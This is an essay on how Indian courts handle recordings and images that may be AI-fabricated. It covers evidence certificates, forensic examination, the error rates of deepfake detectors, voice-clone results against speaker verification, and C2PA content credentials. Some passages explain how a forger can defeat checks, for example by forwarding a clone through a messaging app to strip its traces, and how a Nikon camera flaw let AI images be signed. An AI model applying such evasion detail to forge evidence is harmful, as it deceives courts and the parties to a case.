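Corroboration by independent evidence is the strongest safeguard because a forger has to fake that evidence too. In August 2025 a special court in Bengaluru convicted Prajwal Revanna, a former MP, of raping a farm labourer and filming the assault. According to *How the SIT proved Prajwal Revanna's guilt* (Chandrashekar, 2025), the main forensic difficulty was proving that he had filmed it. The survivor testified, and investigators matched photographs. Open's *Prajwal Revanna convicted of rape* reports that DNA on clothing from the scene matched his and that investigators also used voice analysis. Mathrubhumi reports that his counsel has since challenged the conviction in the High Court, arguing in part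 that the prosecution did not prove the chain of custody. Even if that argument weakened some of the evidence, the survivor's account of the assault would not depend on that evidence.

In the loan case, the lender might have a bank record of withdrawing five lakh in cash the day before the alleged loan, or messages in which the borrower asks for more time. If she has only the clip and her own testimony, the decision depends on whether the judge believes her.

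Courts sometimes doubt a recording without mentioning AI. In one maintenance dispute, a husband relied on a transcript of a conversation between his wife and her mother to prove adultery. The Delhi High Court agreed with the family court that the transcript was doubtful because he had produced neither the recording nor the phone that held it. It added that a conversation between the two women could not prove an affair with someone who was not part of that conversation.

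### When nobody objects

These safeguards are much weaker if the opponent does not use them. According to Pandit and Shetty, courts ordinarily admit chats, emails and other digital messages once a party files the certificate, and forensic examination follows only if someone disputes the record or the circumstances look suspicious. Pandit and Shetty give no figures, and nobody seems to have counted how often trial judges apply the *Ram Singh* tests on their own initiative.

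The rules work against a party who stays silent. The test in *Ram Singh* becomes very strict only when the speaker denies the voice. Under *Sonu*, a party who did not object to a missing certificate at trial cannot do so on appeal. And if the borrower never answers the summons, perhaps because it went to an old address, the judge may hear the case without him. The lender would then play the clip and identify the voice, with nobody to contradict her. A fabricated recording is probably most dangerous in an undefended suit like this one.

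Even in a contested case, a court may rely on paperwork about a recording without listening to it. In May, the Delhi High Court (2026) considered a corruption case in which the trial judge had summoned the audio recordings but decided there was a case to answer without hearing them, relying on voice identification memos and a laboratory report. According to LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Quashes Charge Orders In CBI Corruption Case*, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) argued that he did not need to listen because the authenticity of the transcript was a matter for trial. The High Court told him to listen before deciding on the charges. Listening would not necessarily expose a cloned voice, but it would at least show the judge whether the conversation included the demand for a bribe on which the case depended.

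### Signers with nothing to gain

The last step of the argument assumes that a forger can get the same certificate as an honest party. That is true when people certify their own phones, but less so when the signer is a bank, a phone company or the operator of a public camera.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 lenders come to court with clips, of which 90 are genuine and 10 are forged, and that all 100 lenders sign certificates. A judge who knew these figures would think a given clip had a 90 per cent chance of being genuine, both before and after seeing its certificate.

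Suppose 100 people ask a bank to certify printed statements, and 10 of the statements are again forgeries. A bank officer compares each one with the bank's records and signs the 90 genuine statements, but carelessly signs one forgery too. The judge sees 91 certified statements, so each has about a 99 per cent chance of being genuine.

A bank officer's certificate is worth more than a litigant's because the officer has no stake in the lawsuit and can check the statement against a record the litigant does not control. The four statutory conditions also suit a bank, whose system records transactions the same way every day, mostly before anyone has thought of suing. In *Arjun Panditrao*, the returning officer's evidence about her office's cameras was useful for similar reasons.

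However, people in official positions can still have an interest in the evidence. The High Court in the same case found that the election officials had withheld a certificate to protect a candidate. A bank that sues a customer over an overdraft certifies its own evidence, and police officers who certify footage of a shooting by their colleagues have an interest in what it shows. A judge has to ask who gains from the record in each case.

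An honest institution can also unknowingly certify a fake. Suppose a fraudster telephones a bank and orders a transfer in a customer's cloned voice. The bank routinely records its calls, and its officer truthfully certifies that the recording is complete and unaltered. The certificate makes it unlikely that one of the parties invented the call afterwards, which is valuable if the bank is not a party, but it does not establish who was speaking.

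For the same reason, the best certificate in the loan case might be for a record other than the clip. If the phone company certifies a record of a six-minute call between the two numbers on the evening of 3 March, the judge knows that the 40-second clip cannot be the whole call.

### Genuine recordings called fake

The existence of convincing fakes also helps people deny what they really said, an advantage lawyers call the liar's dividend. In the loan case, the clip may be genuine and complete, and the borrower may find it easier to call it AI than to say they repaid part of the loan.

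Under section 104 of the BSA, whoever wants a judgment based on certain facts has to prove them, so the lender always had to prove that the borrower made the admission. IndiaLaw's *Deepfakes and digital evidence* warns that the mere possibility of fabrication shifts the burden of proof onto the complainant, but strictly, the burden was already hers. The borrower's denial can still add months of delay and a laboratory examination to her case.

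Reddy argues that proving nobody has manipulated a video is technically much harder than proving somebody has, so a prosecutor who had to prove a recording genuine might face a task beyond current forensic science. This difficulty is less serious because courts do not require scientific certainty. A civil judge can find a recording genuine because the phone records, the bank withdrawal and the borrower's own messages make any other explanation improbable. Criminal trials require a higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the fact that software could have made such a video does not by itself create a reasonable doubt.

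Judges can also be too suspicious. In a 2024 case, a husband appealed to the Delhi High Court against an order to pay 75,000 rupees in maintenance. His lawyer showed the judges photographs that he said proved the wife's adultery, but they could not tell whether she was the person in them. They took judicial notice (accepted as fact without evidence) that we are "living in the era of deepfakes", and said that the husband would perhaps have to prove his claim before the family court. The Week's *In deepfake era photos claiming adultery by spouse to be proved* (2024) reports that they dismissed the appeal.

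The outcome was sensible because the husband had not mentioned adultery in his reply to his wife's maintenance application and the photographs were unclear. The reference to deepfakes added little. If judges doubted any photograph because deepfakes exist, people with genuine evidence, especially those who could not afford an expert, would suffer along with forgers.

### What courts have asked of a party who alleges AI

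A recent example is a Delhi High Court case brought by BPTP, a property developer. Thapliyal (2026), in *AI-Generated Voice Claim*, reported the order on 29 September 2026. BPTP accused Nitin Naresh of disobeying an earlier order and asked the judge to hear a recording of about 12 minutes in which he allegedly tried to extort money from its representative. Naresh, who had no lawyer, denied that the conversation took place. He said the voice could be an AI clone of his, objected to the electronic evidence and asked for a forensic examination.

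Justice Tushar Rao Gedela decided to establish whether the recording was genuine before reaching any conclusion. According to Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (2026), he ordered the recording sent under seal to the Central Forensic Science Laboratory (CFSL) at the CBI's headquarters. The laboratory was also to receive the original recording and the device that made it, so that it could examine them and determine the hash value. The judge gave the laboratory four weeks and listed the case for 2 November. No published finding on the recording seems to have followed.

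Naresh apparently had to do very little to obtain this. He denied the call, gave a possible explanation and asked for a test, and the report mentions no demand that he first produce an expert or any sign of cloning. BPTP had to hand over the original device. This division of the burden seems fair at the start of a dispute, because only the party with the device can supply it, while an alleged speaker may know only that he never said the words. But it was one judge's order in a case with possible criminal consequences, and a district judge hearing a five-lakh debt claim may be slower to send a phone to a central laboratory.

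In July 2025 the Madras High Court took a similar view in a corruption case. It ruled that the fear that someone had altered a video was no ground for refusing a forensic examination and made one more necessary (Sajeev, 2025, *Madras HC Allows Forensic Examination Of Video In Corruption Case*). On that reasoning, the borrower's suspicion of AI justifies examining the lender's phone but does not yet justify disbelieving her. In other disputes the speaker's side has alleged tampering outright. Bar and Bench's *Audio clip linking former Manipur CM Biren Singh to Manipur violence* reports that the central government told the Supreme Court that audio clips about the former chief minister were manipulated.

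A court can also order the person whose voice is in dispute to give a voice sample. In December 2025 the Supreme Court directed a senior police officer in Uttar Pradesh to give one to the Telangana state laboratory in Hyderabad for comparison with a disputed clip (The Week, *SC orders forensic test of UP DIG's voice clip*, 2025). The other party had to supply the original clip or a link to it. The laboratory then asked for a transcript and a formal letter before it would record the officer, and in February the Supreme Court of India (2026) had to clarify that the test was being done on its order, not at the request of the local police.

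The Delhi High Court upheld a similar direction to a suspect to give a voice sample in a CBI case over intercepted calls. Verdictum's *Moin Akhtar Qureshi v. Central Bureau of Investigation* reports that the court did not regard giving a sample as forced testimony against oneself. The text he was to read aloud could not include incriminating sentences from the disputed calls. The court left the admissibility and weight of the calls to the trial.

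Choosing a neutral laboratory matters when a government is involved in the dispute. In December 2025 an opposition leader in Punjab published an audio clip in which police officers seemed to discuss stopping rival candidates from filing nominations for local elections. Four days before the vote, the High Court asked the state and its election commission to send the clip to a central laboratory, according to NewsDrum's *Send audio clip purportedly featuring Patiala SSP's conversation to CFSL Chandigarh*. On 4 February it told the commission to send the clip to an agency outside the state's control, as NewsDrum's *Send Patiala SSP audio clip to independent agency for forensic test* reports. The elections were over by then, so voters could not have used the laboratory's findings.

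Indian courts have moved much faster in cases where a person wants fake images of herself removed from the internet. The Pioneer's *Bombay HC orders removal of Priety Zinta deepfakes* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered the removal of deepfakes of the actor Preity Zinta after her lawyer identified nearly 275 websites that carried them. The court found a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough on first examination to justify temporary relief. In September the Delhi High Court told Meta to remove allegedly AI-altered photographs on a woman's complaint, according to Outlook India's *Delhi HC Orders Takedown Of 'AI-Morphed' Images, Issues Notices To CJP Leaders* (2026). These orders give little guidance on what the borrower would have to show, because the complainants wanted images taken down and nobody was asking the court to rely on them as proof of what had happened.

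A suspected forgery can also lead to a criminal inquiry. In November 2026 the Allahabad High Court ordered a senior police officer to investigate an apparently AI-generated high school marksheet submitted to it. Upadhyay (2026), in *AI-Generated Marksheet Produced Before Court?*, reports that the court was concerned for its own dignity. A marksheet is easier to check than a voice recording, because the school or examination board that supposedly issued it should have its own record of the marks.

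No Indian appeal court seems to have settled how much a party must show before a judge takes an allegation of AI fabrication seriously. TaxGuru's article on deepfakes advises lawyers to make specific objections instead of general denials, and judges would be sensible to require them too. The borrower could say where he was on the evening of 3 March, produce his own call history, identify the voice notes from which the lender could have cloned his voice, and offer a voice sample. An honest borrower can do most of this easily. If he refuses, without good reason, to give a sample, the judge may infer that it would have counted against him.

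## What forensic examination can and cannot settle

If the judge in the loan case follows the Delhi High Court's order in the BPTP dispute and sends the lender's phone and pen drive to a laboratory, the examiner can look at much more than the sound of the borrower's voice. How much the examination settles depends on which version of the file the laboratory receives and which questions the judge asks.

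### What an examiner looks at

A phone's recorder saves sound in a container, a set of labelled blocks that hold the length, sampling rate, compression method and sometimes a date. Recording apps arrange these blocks differently, so the examiner can make test recordings on the lender's phone and compare their layout with the clip's. If the clip has the layout of an editing program, someone has put it through that program, though perhaps only to trim a silence. The dates are weaker evidence because free software can change them.

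The lender's phone is often more useful than the clip. Its call log may show a six-minute call on the evening a 40-second clip was recorded, and the recording app's database may still list the longer file from which the lender cut the clip. If the voice was cloned, the log may show no call, or the browser history may include a voice-cloning site. But a forger can use another device, and five months of ordinary use can overwrite deleted data.

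For photographs and video, examiners also use sensor noise. The pixels in a camera's sensor respond slightly differently to light, which leaves a faint, fixed pattern in every picture. An examiner takes many pictures with the camera, extracts the pattern and looks for it in the disputed image. A wholly AI-generated picture lacks this pattern, and so does the area around a swapped face.

Microphones leave much weaker signatures than camera sensors, but a recording made near mains wiring may contain a hum. The hum follows the frequency of India's mains supply, which drifts around 50 cycles a second in the same way across the grid. An examiner with a log of the grid's frequency can sometimes date a recording by matching its hum to the log, or find a jump in the hum where someone cut the recording.

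Cuts can leave other discontinuities. The background noise may change abruptly, or the echo of a word may stop too soon. Lossy compression also processes sound in short blocks, and saving an edited file can leave traces of two sets of blocks that do not line up. These methods find joins, but a clip that simply stops early contains none. If the borrower waited until the very end of the call to mention the three lakh he had repaid, the lender could leave this out by stopping the clip earlier. The call log would be better evidence that she had done so.

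### What forwarding destroys

| Trace | In the phone's own file | After a messaging app recompresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and dates | Can point to a recorder or an editor | Mostly gone, because the app writes its own |
| Call log, databases, deleted files | On the phone, if nobody has wiped them | Still on the phone, but not on a pen drive |
| Camera sensor pattern | Usually detectable | Weaker, and resizing may remove it |
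| Mains hum | Detectable if the microphone picked it up | Sometimes survives |
| Joins between pieces of sound | Often detectable | Changes in noise and echo may survive, finer traces rarely do |
| Features of the voice | Usable if there is enough clear speech | Usually survive, with more uncertainty |
| Traces of cloning software | Depends on the detector | Often weaker or gone |

The last row is a serious problem for automated detectors, which are programs trained on real and fake clips to tell them apart. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), successful detection often depends on traces above 8 kHz. GSM, an older mobile phone standard, and Opus, which messaging apps commonly use for voice notes, discard those frequencies to save bandwidth. A traditional phone call has almost nothing above 4 kHz, so even a genuine recording of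 one gives a detector almost nothing to inspect in that range.

Forwarding a recording therefore helps a forger. If the lender sends the clone to herself through a messaging app, she removes much of the evidence of forgery and gains an innocent explanation for what is left. A judge who orders an examination should ask for the earliest surviving copy and the device that made it. If neither is available, the laboratory may have little to report, and that doesn't count for or against the recording.

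### Matching a voice

To compare voices, an examiner needs a recording known to be the borrower's, preferably of similar speech and made over a similar phone. She measures features such as pitch and vocal tract resonances. Automatic systems reduce each recording to a list of numbers and calculate how close the two lists are.

A close match between two voices means little on its own, because many men of the same age and region sound alike. A careful examiner therefore reports a ratio, for example that the similarities are 20 times more probable if the speaker is the borrower than if he is another man from the same district. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the speaker is the borrower, because that chance also depends on the other evidence, which the judge must weigh.

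A voice clone undermines the comparison because it is designed to have the borrower's features. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a test of a leading speaker-verification model. The model wrongly accepted a stranger's real voice only 0.01% of the time, but clones from all three systems tested often got past it. The clones' average similarity scores were above 0.55, on a scale where two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8.

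A strong voice match is good evidence against a human impersonator but poor evidence against a voice clone, so the examiner has to consider synthesis separately. If the loan recording is real but has been cut, a match would be correct but would not help the borrower, since he did say those words.

### How well detectors and listeners do

The most relevant tests use fakes that really circulated. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors from universities, government and companies on 232 images and 173 videos, real and fake, that people had shared on social media between 2018 and September 2025, mostly about American politics. Fact-checkers or news organisations had established which were genuine. The study measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, which is 50% for guessing. The best academic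 or government detector reached 74.78% on images and 73.67% on videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but they also struggled with these videos, and simple manipulations could mislead them.

The collection contains no separate audio clips, and the well-known politicians in it are unlike a borrower in a private dispute. It does resemble courtroom evidence in one way, because most of the material had passed through platforms that shrink and compress files. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, found the same weakness in detectors tested on a laboratory set of more than 500,000 fake images. Ordinary JPEG compression could sharply reduce the detectors' performance, and fewer than half of them had an AUC above 60%.

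*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the AUC of leading audio detectors was about half lower on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024, than on earlier benchmarks. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on the same collection. Both detectors and fakes have changed since, so those figures no longer describe current products.

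Audio detectors do much better on material that resembles their training data. In Müller and Choong's listening game, a detector correctly classified 94.5% of the English clips that players also heard. Its accuracy was lowest on two newer kinds of voice generator, at 83.7% and 84.7%. The researchers warn that such detectors often fail on voice systems absent from their training data. They built the detector themselves, Müller also works for a company that sells synthetic voices, and the clips came from research collections, not from phones seized in lawsuits.

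The human players misjudged about three clips in ten and improved a little with practice. Their average accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, then levelled off. They saw the right answer each time, which a judge does not. Native English speakers had no significant advantage over other players.

The evidence that voice clones pass as the real speaker more often than not also has limits. Tang collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, but the ten most active listeners supplied 30% of them, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Neither study tested people who had known the speaker for years. A borrower's wife might notice a wrong turn of phrase that a stranger would miss, though she is unlikely to be a neutral witness.

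### What a flagged clip is worth

Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips. A flagged clip then has a 90% chance of being fake only if half the clips tested are fake.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 disputed clips, or 5%, are fake. The detector flags 45 of the fakes and 95 of the 950 genuine clips, so 45 of the 140 flagged clips are fake, about 32%. Of the 860 clips it clears, 5 are fake, about 0.6%. The table repeats the calculation with half the clips fake, and then with a weaker detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 30% of genuine clips.

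| Detector | Share of disputed clips that are fake | Chance that a flagged clip is fake | Chance that a cleared clip is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 10% wrongly flagged | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 90% caught, 10% wrongly flagged | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 70% caught, 30% wrongly flagged | 5% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 70% caught, 30% wrongly flagged | 50% | 70% | 30% |

The first detector is 90 per cent accurate in both of its rows, so its accuracy figure does not show the difference between them. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of commercial image detectors, warns that accuracy alone can mislead in this way when real and fake items are unequal in number, and recommends reporting the error rates for each separately. An expert who tells a court only that her software is "90 per cent accurate" leaves out these separate error rates, which the judge needs most.

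The weaker detector is plausible. The best AUC that Lin and colleagues found among free tools was about 74%, which usually goes with error rates roughly like the weaker detector's. If the loan clip has been through a messaging app, the rows for the weaker detector may be the better guide.

Nobody knows what share of disputed recordings in Indian courts are fake, but a judge can estimate the odds in a particular case from the other evidence. A flag from the first detector multiplies those odds by nine, whatever they are. If the phone company's record shows a call between the two numbers at the right time, a clone is improbable, and a flag should raise her suspicion only a little. If the record shows no call, she should already be suspicious, and a flag might reasonably settle the matter.

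Running the clip through three detectors does not provide three independent opinions, because programs trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

### The Manipur recordings

India's most prominent dispute over audio evidence shows how little a laboratory may be able to settle. Violence between the Meitei and Kuki-Zo-Hmar communities in the north-eastern state of Manipur began in May 2023 and has killed at least 260 people. A Kuki human rights trust cited leaked recordings when it asked the Supreme Court to order an investigation. Scroll's *SC directs forensic examination of full audio clip allegedly linking Manipur violence* describes a voice that takes credit for how the conflict started and for protecting people who had looted police armouries. The trust says the voice belongs to N. Biren Singh, who was chief minister until February 2025. The Union government says the recordings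 were manipulated.

In February 2025 the trust's lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, told the Court that Truth Labs, a private laboratory, had matched the voice to Singh's. Accounts differ on what the laboratory's 93% figure measured. Scroll describes it as certainty, The Wire (2025) as probability, and NDTV's *Forensic Report Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated* (2026) quotes Bhushan as calling it a "match". A 93% similarity between two voices does not mean a 93% chance that Singh was speaking, so a court would need to know which one Truth Labs meant.

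The Court asked a central laboratory in Guwahati for its own report and was dissatisfied with the result in May. The Wire reports that on 19 August 2025 the judges complained that the exercise seemed "misdirected", because they had asked for a voice comparison and the laboratory thought they wanted to know whether the recording was authentic. Six days later the Supreme Court of India (2025) noted that the laboratory had made no clear finding on the voice. It sent the clips to the National Forensic Sciences University (NFSU) in Gandhinagar, Gujarat, and asked whether anyone had edited them and whether the speaker was the same person as in an admitted sample.

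NFSU reported on 10 October 2025 that the four exhibits it received showed signs of tampering and were unfit for voice comparison, and it gave no opinion on the speaker. The trust then objected that the Manipur police had sent only four short extracts. LiveLaw gives lengths that total 4 minutes 21 seconds, from a recording of 48 minutes 46 seconds. If the trust is right, the laboratory had less than a tenth of the recording, in pieces that somebody had certainly cut. On 7 January 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) ordered that the full 48 minutes go to NFSU with the same two questions.

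In its second report, dated 30 March 2026, NFSU found that the clip had been edited but found no deepfake or AI-based editing, according to Yadav in *Manipur violence*. It still could not reach a conclusion about the clip's authenticity or the speaker's identity. Bhushan said that someone at a meeting with the chief minister had recorded it on his phone, then edited out his own voice so that nobody could identify him.

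If that is true, the recording has the same problem as the lender's cut clip. The remaining words may be genuine, but nobody outside the meeting can tell what the missing ones would have added. On 6 April Bhushan gave the original length as 54 minutes, but the full recording he offered on 30 April lasted 2 hours 26 minutes.

In its order of 6 April the Supreme Court of India (2026) asked why NFSU could not compare at least the untampered portions. This was a good question, since a cut in one part of a recording does not change the voice in the rest. There may be a good reason, such as the editor having re-saved the whole file at low quality, but the orders mention only unspecified "technical issues". The judges also asked whether NFSU stood by an earlier finding that the comparison samples, taken from the state broadcaster Doordarshan, had been modified too and, if so, whether the laboratory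 needed to record Singh directly.

On 30 April the Supreme Court of India (2026) accepted Bhushan's offer of a pen drive copied from the original device, and told Manipur to supply admitted recordings of Singh for comparison. It did not order Singh to give a fresh sample or provide for NFSU to receive the device. This arrangement is weaker than the one in the BPTP case, where the laboratory was to get both the device and the recording.

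NFSU's third report, dated 30 July 2026, again found alterations that made it impossible to authenticate the recording or compare the voice. Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Weekly Roundup*, reports that the judges gave both sides the report on 7 August but ordered them to keep it confidential. The government's lawyer told the judges the longer recording had 41 alterations and asked them to dismiss the petition with costs. Bar and Bench quotes her as saying she had been "told" this figure after asking a forensic doctor for a letter. Because the report is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the 41 are deleted sentences, pauses in the recording or something else. The judges adjourned the case, and no ruling on the recordings seems to have followed.

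The findings of Truth Labs and NFSU do not necessarily conflict, because a voice can match in an edited recording and the laboratories may have examined different files. NFSU's refusal to give an opinion does not rule out Singh as the speaker. After three reports from the same laboratory, the published record supports the conclusion that somebody edited the recordings, but it does not establish who is speaking. The best remaining evidence is probably the original phone and the person who used it, but he fears the consequences of coming forward.

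### Time, money and testing the expert

The Manipur orders also roughly show how long an examination takes. The Supreme Court asked for each report within about six weeks of NFSU getting the material. Counting from the date of the order, the first took 46 days, the second 82 and the third 91, including the time the parties spent delivering files. A district judge hearing a five-lakh loan dispute would presumably wait longer, without the Supreme Court watching and with the laboratory also handling police work. The government paid for the first two NFSU examinations. In a civil suit, the judge can appoint an expert to carry out a scientific investigation and order one of the parties to deposit the cost.

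A judge who receives a forensic report still has to decide whether to trust its method. US federal judges use the factors the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Indian trial judges have no such checklist for admitting expert opinion, and mostly consider the method when deciding how much weight to give the opinion.

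In *State of Himachal Pradesh v. Jai Lal* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an expert must give the judge the scientific criteria for testing the expert's conclusions, so that the judge can form an independent view. Section 45 of the BSA makes the grounds of an expert's opinion relevant, including any experiments behind it.

In the case of the loan clip, the borrower's lawyer could ask which file the examiner tested and whether it had been through a messaging app. If she used a detector, he could ask how often it wrongly flags genuine phone recordings, how often it misses clones, and whether anyone has measured either rate in the language the parties speak, since most detectors were trained on English. If she can say only that the program displayed "87% human", the judge has no criteria for testing that conclusion and should give it very little weight.

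## What content credentials would add to a certificate

A forensic examiner works backwards from the traces a recording still carries. If the device had signed the file when saving it, anyone could check later whether the file had changed, and much of that work would be unnecessary. The main open standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it draws on earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft. C2PA calls the signed record a content credential.

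### How a credential works

Suppose that on the day of the loan the lender photographed five lakh rupees in cash on her kitchen table, with a phone that supports the standard. C2PA (2026) sets out what happens next in version 2.3 of its technical specification:

1. The camera app writes a set of statements about the photograph, called assertions. They can include the phone's model, the time and place, and a small preview.
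2. It computes a hash of the file and adds that as another assertion, which ties the credential to this photograph and no other.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim", with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that the phone's security hardware can hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with access to the private key could have produced it.
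5. If possible, it sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, an outside service that returns a signed statement of the time.
6. It stores the whole package inside the photograph's file.

If somebody later alters the picture, it no longer matches its recorded hash, and if they alter the stated time, that assertion no longer matches the signed claim. The standard accepts only SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512, so disputes about MD5 collisions do not arise.

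A content credential without a timestamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or the issuer revokes it, which could easily happen before an Indian civil suit reaches trial. A timestamp lets a court still establish that the certificate was valid on the day of signing. It proves that the signature existed by a certain time, but not how long before that somebody took the picture.

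Anyone, including a forger, can generate a key, so C2PA publishes a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts and, as C2PA (2025) explains, a separate list for timestamp services. It also runs a conformance programme that vets products against security requirements. Checking software labels a credential "valid" if the signature is sound and nobody has altered the credential since, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads back to an accepted authority. A forger with a home-made key can produce a valid credential but not a trusted one, so an expert should tell the judge which kind she found.

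The signer, normally the company that makes the device or program, does not vouch for everything in the credential. C2PA separates "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. Anything a person types belongs in the gathered group. If the lender captioned her photograph "cash for the borrower", the credential would preserve the caption, but the phone maker would not be vouching for it.

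Credentials can also record edits. C2PA gives a shortened audio stream as an example of a file derived from another. If the lender cuts a recording with software that supports the standard, the software signs a new credential that lists the cut and includes the old credential as an "ingredient". The new file does not contain the old recording, so nobody can use it to check the old hash. As C2PA explains in its guide for general readers, a court would have to rely on the check that the software made at the time of the edit. Later signers may remove some assertions, such as a location that would endanger a photographer, but they must record the removal and may not remove the list of edits or the hash.

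Lawyers should be careful with the standard's vocabulary, because C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that a program can verify as untampered, which is close to what a court would call integrity. According to its guide, provenance alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

### What signs at capture in late 2026

| Product | What it signs | Position |
|---|---|---|
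| Leica M11-P | Photographs | First consumer camera to sign, in October 2023 |
| Sony cameras, selected models | Photographs, not video | On sale to individual photographers |
| Google's Pixel Camera app | Photographs | Top security rating in C2PA's programme |
| Nikon Z6III | Photographs | Nikon suspended the service in September 2025 |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photographs from the main camera, in an optional mode | Apple's own system, outside C2PA |

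Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that the service still did not support video in December 2026. Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, reports that it has opened to individuals, who pay for a licence. Adobe's editing programs and some AI image generators also write credentials. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reports that Google's messaging app on Android can now display credentials on photographs, video and audio, though it does not tell the user whether the content is real.

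Apple's system differs from C2PA's in ways that matter to a court. Apple (2026) explains that the camera sensor signs the picture data before it reaches the phone's operating system, and that Apple's servers then develop the image. Each picture carries two times from Apple's timestamp service, and Apple guarantees that the photographer took it between them. The phone updates the earlier time every 15 minutes on average. This earlier time prevents someone from passing off an old file as a new photograph, which a single timestamp cannot do.

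Apple also designed the system so that an outsider cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. This protects photographers in dangerous places. But Part A of the Indian certificate identifies the device by serial number and IMEI, and the borrower's expert could not use Apple's signature to confirm that a picture came from that phone.

None of the products in the table signs a recording of a phone call, although C2PA's format covers audio.

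### Credential and certificate compared

| | Section 63 certificate | Content credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches | The person in charge of the device, and an expert | Usually the maker of the device or program |
| When the hash protects from | The day the signers compute it, perhaps months later | The moment the device signs the file |
| What the signer asserts | Details of the device, its proper working, the record's source and hash | How the file began, and any edits that later programs recorded |
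| Who can check it | Anyone can recompute the hash, but only questioning tests the rest | Anyone with checking software |
| What a false statement costs | Up to seven years in prison | The maker can lose its certificate |
| Whose voice it is | Not covered | Not covered |

The biggest difference is that protection would start earlier. The hash on the lender's certificate came five months too late to reveal her cut. If her phone had signed the recording when the call ended, it would have been protected before she could edit it.

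A phone maker is also better placed to vouch for a file than a lender who certifies her own phone. The maker has no stake in a five-lakh debt, and its product should not sign a file that came from elsewhere. A trusted credential therefore separates genuine files from imported ones, which the lender's own signature cannot do.

Content credentials are most useful to an honest party whose opponent claims the evidence is fake. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that his human rights group, WITNESS, began building its own capture tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as falsified.

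However, the phone maker vouches only for its product, not for the scene photographed. A trusted credential on the photograph of the cash would be good evidence that a phone took the picture that day, but the money might still belong to the lender's brother or have gone back into the cupboard afterwards. The borrower's lawyer can cross-examine the lender, but not the phone maker, about this, which is a good reason to keep her signature.

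The penalties for a false credential also differ from those for a false certificate. Someone who gets a phone to sign a fake has signed nothing herself, so a prosecutor could not charge her with signing a false certificate based on the credential alone. The offence of making a false record to mislead a court would still apply.

### How credentials fail

The most common failure is losing the credential. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it out. The messaging app that changed the hash of the lender's clip would probably have removed a credential as well. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the credential online and find it through a hidden watermark or a fingerprint of the content, but that works only if somebody stored the copy.

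A signing camera can also photograph a screen showing a fake, and the credential will still be correct because a real camera took the picture. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's system. Sony says it can verify that a subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image. A depth check on a photograph cannot detect the equivalent for sound, which is a cloned voice playing through a loudspeaker.

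The worst failure is a trusted signature on an image that no camera took. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) included an AI-generated image with a credential from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the top rating in the table above. A judge should therefore treat even a trusted credential as strong but rebuttable evidence, and consider the alleged forger's skill and motive. Most people in a loan dispute have little of this skill, but they could pay someone who does.

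*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an independent security study, finds that the only security claims in C2PA's specifications are that checking software can detect tampering with the credential and changes to certain parts of the file. The study argues that a provenance system should detect a change to any part of the file, and that all conforming checkers should agree on whether a credential is valid. Without that agreement, two honest experts could check the same photograph with different programs and give a judge opposite answers. The study also finds that some promotional material has overstated what the technology delivers.

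*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a credential claiming human authorship can pass every cryptographic check even when an AI model made the picture. The signature proves only who made the claim, so a careless or dishonest signer can make a false one. The paper also describes attackers stripping a credential and attaching a new one with different assertions. The trust list is a partial defence, because the attacker needs a key that the list recognises.

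### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6III camera in a firmware update in late August 2025. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a flaw in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one. Adam Horshack, a photography forum user, found that the mode would accept a picture without credentials from another camera, and that the Z6III would then sign the result.

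PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a man who started with a photograph of a screenshot. By 22 September he had moved on to a digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, which passed validation.

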